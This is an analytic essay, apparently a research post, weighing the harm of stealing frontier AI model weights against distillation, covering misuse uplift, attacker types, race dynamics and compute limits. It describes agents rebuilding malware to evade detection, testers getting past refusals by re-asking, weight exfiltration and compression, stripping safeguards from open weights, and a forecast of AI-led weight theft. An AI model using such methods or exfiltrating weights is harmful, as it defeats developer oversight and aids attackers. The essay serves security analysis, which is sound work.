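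These trials are only indirect evidence about theft. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so their participants had much of what a thief would have had. Nearly 90% of Zhang's participants reported little difficulty getting dangerous information from models that did have safeguards. Stealing the weights of a mid-2025 model would therefore have given a novice little beyond an ordinary account, but providers have since tightened their filters. More importantly, both trials compared access to models with access to the internet alone. A trial that gave one group an unguarded frontier model and another the best open-weight model would measure the gain directly, but nobody has published one.

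For hacking, the evidence comes from real attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic published cases involving spies, extortionists and politically motivated individuals. One operator, whose methods match those of the Russian state hacking group Midnight Blizzard, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until they didn't. In another case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

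All these attackers used ordinary Claude models. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or the Mythos models apart from Zhipu's distillation attempt. Its evidence covers only attackers it caught on its own service, but it shows that hackers can do serious harm without the best model. Anthropic thinks the greater danger from AI is that it makes every stage of an attack faster and cheaper, rather than that it writes exploits.

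### Models that nobody can download or freely query

Developers often restrict the models that would help attackers most. In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes as access for a few major technology companies. The companies were to fix their software before attackers had similar help.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview's lead is clearest in writing exploits for known flaws. On a test that requires complete attacks, it succeeded in 29.2% of runs, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*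 independently found a step up, mainly in multi-stage simulated attacks.

Mythos Preview's advantage in finding new flaws is less certain. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use, so the organisations may have searched harder. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw. A thief's gain would also depend on which version they stole. Epoch AI says an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better.

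Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, so other closed developers would have reached its level around November 2026 if they had kept to the trend. Open-weight models, which are six or seven months behind closed ones in hacking, would follow in May or June 2027. By this estimate, someone who stole the weights in April 2026 would have had more than a year before anyone could download a comparable model.

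The window may be shorter. According to Barry, GLM-5.3 matched the level that closed frontier models had reached six or seven months earlier. Epoch AI published the comparison in October, so that level dates from around Mythos Preview's announcement, and GLM-5.3 may already be near Mythos Preview's level. AISI cautions that its own estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat jumps like this one. A reasonable guess for the window is six months to a little over a year. During that time, the thief would have the model without Anthropic's filters or its restriction to approved customers.

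### Models that anyone can download

If an intelligence agency stole Mythos Preview's weights, they would help one attacker, but a distilled student may end up on a public website where any attacker can download it. Anthropic argued in February that illicit distillation spreads dangerous abilities without their safeguards, and that the risk multiplies if a developer publishes the student's weights. A state with stolen weights has reasons to keep them secret. Being recognised as the thief would hurt it diplomatically, and Banerjee thinks the victim would strengthen its security and might not give the thief a second chance.

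The added harm in either case is roughly

added harm = N × (h₁ − h₀),

where N is the number of attackers who get the model, h₁ is the average harm each does with it, and h₀ is the harm each would have done with the next best tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stolen model lets one state service carry out five more serious break-ins a year. A published student that gives 20,000 petty criminals one extra chance in a thousand each would lead to twenty. The state's five break-ins might still do more damage, because a state picks more important targets. The sum shows only that a small gain for many people can outweigh a large gain for one.

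CNAS (2026), an American think tank, adds that companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights, but distillation bypasses those defences because it doesn't require access to the weights. For misuse, however, a distilled model is weakest in the areas that providers guard most heavily, as the chemistry test showed. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that how much ability distillation transfers overall is unclear and disputed.

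The harm from publishing a distilled student also depends on what people could have downloaded otherwise. If Moonshot and Zhipu could have built nearly the same models without Claude's answers, distillation gave attackers those models only a few weeks sooner, but it could have been half a year sooner if the answers saved the companies that much time. The evidence isn't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

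Publishers can reduce the danger a little before release. Zhipu had security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions before it offered the model more widely, and it published the weights last. Tse and colleagues note that once the weights are out, one skilled team can strip the safeguards and republish the modified model, and ordinary users only have to download it.

### A small criminal or terrorist group

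A group of a few people could use two of the thief's advantages: a model without safeguards and the privacy to use it. It is unlikely to have the staff to distil a trillion-parameter model or to study its internals. It could rent one server to run a private copy, but it would have trouble stealing the weights, since *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged current defences good enough to stop criminal syndicates. It would probably be unable to buy them either, since Banerjee imagines a price of $100 million or more and expects that only countries racing to build advanced AI would pay it.

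The group already has cheaper options. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks from AISI's testers, but they got past this by asking again. One long attempt on a simulated company network cost them about $85 with Claude Opus and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro was clearly weaker, but an attacker with many possible victims can afford many failures at that price. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from October in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000.

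Criminals can also steal access to a model instead of its weights. A ShinyHunters affiliate stole an AI company's API key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic can cut off a stolen key, but stealing another is much easier than stealing a model.

Theft therefore adds very little for such a group, and almost nothing with a three-month lag, because the group could wait three months and download something similar. A twelve-month lag would make stolen weights much more attractive, especially for writing exploits. In biology, the models that gave Hong and colleagues' novices bad advice were about a year older than those that gave Rodriguez and colleagues better answers, so a year's lead could sometimes mean getting correct instructions instead of wrong ones. The group would still have to carry them out by hand, and few of the novices managed that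 even for a harmless version of the process.

### A state security service

A state service is the attacker most able to steal the weights and make full use of them. It can run many copies, remove the refusals, and train the model further on its own collection of exploits. But it already has skilled hackers and good tools, so the model would mostly add speed and scale. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about older hacking software, which sophisticated attackers were using long before language models.

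The operator resembling Midnight Blizzard gives some idea of what such a service would gain. It planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and drone manufacturers, and used AI at every stage. Because it worked through an API, Anthropic was eventually able to notice the operation, shut it down and learn which organisations the group was targeting. The operator could have kept its work private by using an open-weight model. It may have chosen Claude for its quality, or merely for convenience. If quality was the reason, stolen weights would have let it use the stronger model in secret.

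Mythos Preview's weights would have offered more than that. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, because companies with access to the best models can fix their flaws before attackers have similar tools. A state that stole a restricted model at launch would take that time away, and the defenders wouldn't know if the developer missed the theft. The Glasswing partners could still use the same model to repair their own products, so the state would do best against organisations outside the programme and customers who were slow to install the partners' repairs.

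A state service, unlike a criminal group, would gain from theft even if open models trailed the public frontier by only three months. That lead would matter little for translation, surveillance or ordinary programming, where a good open model is nearly as useful. But the public frontier excludes restricted models like Mythos Preview, and stealing one would still give the service a lead of perhaps six months or more in hacking. If the lag were twelve months, stolen weights would also be useful for ordinary intelligence work, and a restricted model could give the service an advantage for well over a year. A distilled student would be a poor substitute in either case, because the service couldn't distil the restricted model.

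### A leaker

A leaker publishes the weights, out of conviction or carelessness, and may have no use for them. The LLaMA leak took little skill, only access to a file that Meta had shared. Kapoor and colleagues cite it as proof that developers can't easily enforce limits on who holds published weights, and NTIA notes that people can pass on copies through file-sharing networks that no single party controls. Banerjee thinks activists who believe in open source are very unlikely to steal weights unless AI makes hacking so much easier than defence that weak attackers could break into a laboratory, though an insider wouldn't have to break in.

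A leak would make the original model as widely available as a published student. Every attacker would get its full abilities at once, including those its filters had hidden, and nobody could withdraw the model. The size of the best models would limit the damage somewhat, since ordinary criminals would have to rent a server or pay someone else to run the model.

Defenders would get the model too, which would help smaller organisations that Project Glasswing had left out. Defenders would have to use it quickly, because an attacker needs only one flaw that they haven't dealt with.

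If open models trail by three months, leaking a model that was already on sale would mostly give attackers capabilities they could soon have downloaded anyway. If open models trail by twelve months, the leak would give criminals who had been using year-old tools a year's progress at once. Leaking a restricted hacking model would be worse in either case, because attackers could use it against organisations that had never had a chance to test their own systems with it.

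## Do these differences matter for races between developers and states?

Unlike a criminal, who can only use a stolen model, a rival developer can also use it to build a better one. The value of theft to a rival therefore depends on both the size of the initial advantage and how long it lasts.

Theft arguably changes a race because it immediately gives the thief the leader's model, however far behind the thief was before. The strongest Chinese developers used distillation and still trailed by four to eight months in 2026. The thief may also take an unreleased model, which a distiller cannot query, and can use copies of it for AI research.

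Banerjee imagines a GPT-8 that OpenAI uses only internally and that makes its research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research in the same way and might overtake the leader. Leading companies do keep stronger models to themselves. Wildeford, in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), adds that they run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users, so they get more out of even the same model.

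### How much a model speeds up research

The best public evidence on this comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

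Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the main measurement, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

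Taken at face value, that guess means Anthropic moved at 2.0 times its old pace with AI's help and would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. Its models therefore made it about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, and this is the part of the acceleration that a thief could hope to copy.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is smaller. A company whose researchers produce ideas faster has good reason to buy more chips to test them on, and once this is counted, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. By the same arithmetic, the models would then have made Anthropic at most 1.33 times as fast. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli means the compute used for experiments.

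Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The scores also come from well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts that they are much evidence about messier work.

AI must speed up individual researchers much more than it speeds up the company as a whole. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on how much computing goes into training it and how well the software uses that computing. If AI speeds up only software improvement, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the rate of overall progress. Improving software takes both researchers' time and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers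 have to work four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that researchers today work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

A thief would therefore gain something like a much larger research staff, but it would still need its own chips to run experiments.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of such a theft is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025). In this scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, by about six months in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence has to choose between stealing OpenBrain's current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one, because it thinks it can perhaps steal the weights only once before OpenBrain notices and tightens its security.

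In the scenario *AI 2027*, China waits until February 2027 and steals the weights of Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. Someone with administrator access helps the spies copy about 4% of the weights from each of 25 servers, and they get all three terabytes out in under two hours. OpenBrain detects the transfer, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team.

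By August DeepCent has adapted Agent-2 and put it to work, but it moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. It is two months behind, down from six, but both companies are moving much faster by then. OpenBrain's AI makes its research on algorithms 25 times as fast as people could manage alone, compared with 10 times at DeepCent. At OpenBrain's pace, two months is about four years of ordinary progress on algorithms. The theft keeps China in the race but doesn't put it ahead, and from then on DeepCent has to train its own models.

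A second theft would be harder. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, takes up about ten terabytes, and the company closes many of its fast internet connections, so smuggling the file out would take more than three months. Compression could cut that to about six days if a thief could first shrink the file sixteenfold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model. Nobody has shown that a model of Agent-3's size would still work after that much compression.

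The forecast has held up unevenly. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026), members of the same team reported that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. China had not pooled its AI companies' chips and researchers in one national project, as it does in the scenario. The team put the Chinese lag at about four months on the Epoch index but suspected it was larger, since no Chinese model seemed to match Mythos Preview. It also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against criminal syndicates and insiders, a standard OpenBrain meets by mid-2026 in the scenario. So China seems to have a weaker motive for stealing weights than it does in the scenario, but an easier target.

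METR's findings have since moved opinion the other way, and Mowshowitz thinks they put the acceleration of research several months ahead of the scenario. Theft also remains a standard part of such forecasts. In AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario from January 2026, China is more than six months behind when it again steals Agent-2. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, includes the AI-led theft of a closed model's complete weights in its predictions for 2027.

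### How the lead fades

The stolen file stays as it was on the day of the theft while the leader goes on improving its own model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a distiller always stays 5 months behind the leader, because it keeps collecting answers from each new release. A thief starts level with the leader but progresses at only 0.6 of the leader's speed. After t months, the thief trails by

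gap = (1 − 0.6) × t = 0.4t months.

The gap reaches 5 months at t = 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 months, so after about a year the thief is no better off than the distiller. The thief's advantage shrinks throughout that year and averages only 2.5 months.

The stolen model might speed up the thief. The table applies the two estimates of how much AI sped up Anthropic, a third (from Tadepalli's upper limit) and two-thirds (from METR's guess). The last two rows assume that the leader's later models also make the leader 50% faster.

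| Effect on research | Thief's speed as a share of the leader's | Gap grows each month by | Months until the thief is 5 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 0.60 | 0.40 | 12.5 |
| Thief a third faster | 0.80 | 0.20 | 25 |
| Thief two-thirds faster | 1.00 | 0 | never |
| Thief a third faster, leader half as fast again | 0.53 | 0.47 | 10.7 |
| Thief two-thirds faster, leader half as fast again | 0.67 | 0.33 | 15 |

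The advantage lasts only if the stolen model lets the thief progress as fast as the leader and the leader then fails to speed up further. That happens only in the third row, which is the least likely case, because a leader whose model helps with research will use it to build a model that helps more. The thief's gain is also smaller than the table allows, because a serious rival already has AI assistants. Moonshot's researchers can use Kimi K3, and Alibaba's were using Claude for research until Anthropic noticed. The stolen model speeds up their work only to the extent that it is better than the assistants they already have.

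Stealing an unreleased model gives the thief more time. If the leader's internal model is 3 months ahead of its public one, a distiller who stays 5 months behind the public model is 8 months behind the internal one. The thief in the first row would take 20 months to fall that far behind.

Whether a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast the leader is progressing. If the leader doubles its pace, a 5-month lag covers twice as much progress as before. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates, American officials worry that a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattack. If progress stays closer to today's pace, a country that trails by a few months has a slightly worse programming assistant.

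### Computing power

The thief's speed of 0.6 was invented, but a formula that Tadepalli takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt shows what it might correspond to:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Suppose a thief has the same model as the leader and an equally good research staff, but only a third of the computing for experiments. It would improve its software at (1/3)^0.45 ≈ 0.61 of the leader's speed, or 0.35 with a tenth of the computing. To make up for having only a tenth, the thief would need 6.6 times the leader's research labour, which it can't get by stealing a model the leader also has.

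Chinese developers, who are the most likely to use stolen weights in a race, are badly short of chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units to estimate how much power its buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

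They estimate that the Horinger site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

A site like Horinger could easily run a stolen model. Eight B300 chips, which can hold a model the size of Kimi K3 and serve about seven agents at once, count as 20 H100s on Cottier and Bye's scale. By that measure, Horinger could run about 28,000 agents around the clock. But this would use every chip on the site, leaving none for the experiments the agents proposed or for training the next model.

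Comparing two data centres is only a crude guide to the computing power of two countries, and China has other ways to get computing. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign cloud computing that China uses remotely at the equivalent of a million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is twelve times Horinger's capacity. But if a thief ran a stolen American model on machines rented abroad, the host company or an intelligence service might find it. Running a distilled student there carries much less of that risk.

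China's own chips probably won't close the gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes and find that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

The other foreign sources may also be cut off. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Washington and the American laboratories acted simultaneously in November against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months.

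This has two opposing effects on the incentive to steal weights. In the illustration, if the distiller's lag grew from 5 months to 9, a thief at 0.6 of the leader's speed would stay ahead of the distiller for 22.5 months instead of 12.5. If the shortage of chips also cut the thief's speed to 0.4, the advantage would last 15 months. On these numbers, a crackdown on distillation makes theft more attractive even when combined with a crackdown on chips.

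### Weights or ideas?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that people who worried about stolen weights were neglecting the methods behind the models, which were more valuable at that stage. A rival that learned these methods could use them in every model it built afterwards, while a stolen model would soon be out of date.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold saving each year. A developer whose methods are a year out of date therefore needs about three times as many chips to get the same result. Stealing the missing year of ideas would help it as much as tripling its chips, and Chinese developers are short of chips.

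Anthropic's behaviour supports this view. It let METR publish the headline finding that its models were improving twice as fast, but removed details such as estimates of algorithmic progress because they could accelerate other developers. It evidently thinks even fairly abstract information about its research would help a competitor.

Stolen ideas, however, help only those who can apply them. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia gains little because it has no large AI project of its own. Stolen weights are easier to use, since the thief needs only enough hardware and skill to run the model.

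The ranking changes once models do much of the research themselves, as Aschenbrenner recognised. He most feared that China would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just as such systems were starting to improve one another, because even a country that had been far behind could then automate its own research. At that point the weights are a source of new ideas, and they remain one after the leader tightens its security.

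METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human direction, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, similarly concluded that models were strong at programming but that nobody had shown one doing research from start to finish by itself.

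Ideas probably still matter more than weights to a rival with good researchers, but weights are becoming more important. Much of this change may have happened already if Cotra is right that Anthropic's researchers work ten times as fast with AI, because a rival who took only Anthropic's methods would have to apply them without that AI.

The same review counts Aschenbrenner's expectation that open models would fade as his clearest mistake. The success of open models affects the value of both kinds of theft, because they give every rival a good research assistant to start with and their developers publish many of their methods.

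### Stealing once and distilling afterwards

A state that steals a model can also distil, and the two methods complement each other well.

After the theft, the leader will release a better model. The thief can then distill it by querying it, as others can, but with the stolen model as the student. The stolen model already has most of the new model's abilities and needs to learn only what changed. If someone had stolen Fable 5, for instance, they could have trained it on answers from Fable 5.1. Thinking Machines Lab trained a student that caught up very quickly with an improved version of itself, but that method used the teacher's token probabilities, which the thief would have only for the old model.

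The stolen weights would also help the thief choose which questions to ask the new model. The thief can compute the probability the stolen model assigns to each of the new model's answers. Low-probability answers show where the leader has made progress, so the thief can use its remaining queries in those areas and skip those where training would add little. An ordinary distiller can do the same with its own student, but a weaker student will assign low probability to more of the answers, many of them about things the leader's models learned long ago. Needing fewer queries helps when the provider is closing accounts and hiding reasoning.

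In the illustration, distilling limits how far the thief falls behind. A thief who could do no more than an ordinary distiller would fall 5 months behind after 12.5 months and stay there. If the better student allowed the thief to hold the gap at 3 months (another invented number), the thief would reach that gap after 7.5 months. It would then keep a 2-month advantage over ordinary distillers for as long as both could go on querying, so the theft would have a lasting but modest effect.

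This also weakens the objection that a thief gets only one chance. Tighter security after a theft protects the next set of weights, but the company still has to sell answers to make money, and the thief can learn from those answers. The company can prevent this for a given model by screening customers more carefully, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5. If it keeps its best models internal, the thief has to rely on its own research and chips again.

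### When theft would decide a race

Theft would be decisive if the stolen model could do most AI research unaided and the thief had nearly as much computing power as the leader. The thief could then keep up with the leader, or overtake it if the leader paused to test its models or debate their safety. An undetected theft would be worse for the leader, which might pause because it believed it was months ahead. No known rival meets both conditions at the end of 2026. Models still need human direction, and China, the country with the strongest motive, lacks the chips. Some American companies have enough chips, but dozens of their engineers would have to know about the stolen model and keep quiet, and the owner could sue in American courts.

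Stealing a restricted or internal frontier model would help a Chinese developer with good engineers, but not decisively. The developer would match the leader for a while and be ahead of other distillers for roughly one to two years, based on the illustration's numbers. The theft would save the most time on research and on the skills that providers block. The developer would benefit more if it could keep distilling afterwards, and more still if the crackdown had stopped its competitors from doing so.

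A stolen model is worth far less to a rival if anyone can already buy access to it. Open-weight models trail the public frontier by about three months for general work. A thief moving at 0.6 of the leader's speed would fall three months behind, level with open-weight models, in seven and a half months, and might spend the first two or three months getting the stolen model to run well on its own chips. A country with no AI industry would gain a private assistant slightly better than a free one, but its position in the race would not improve.
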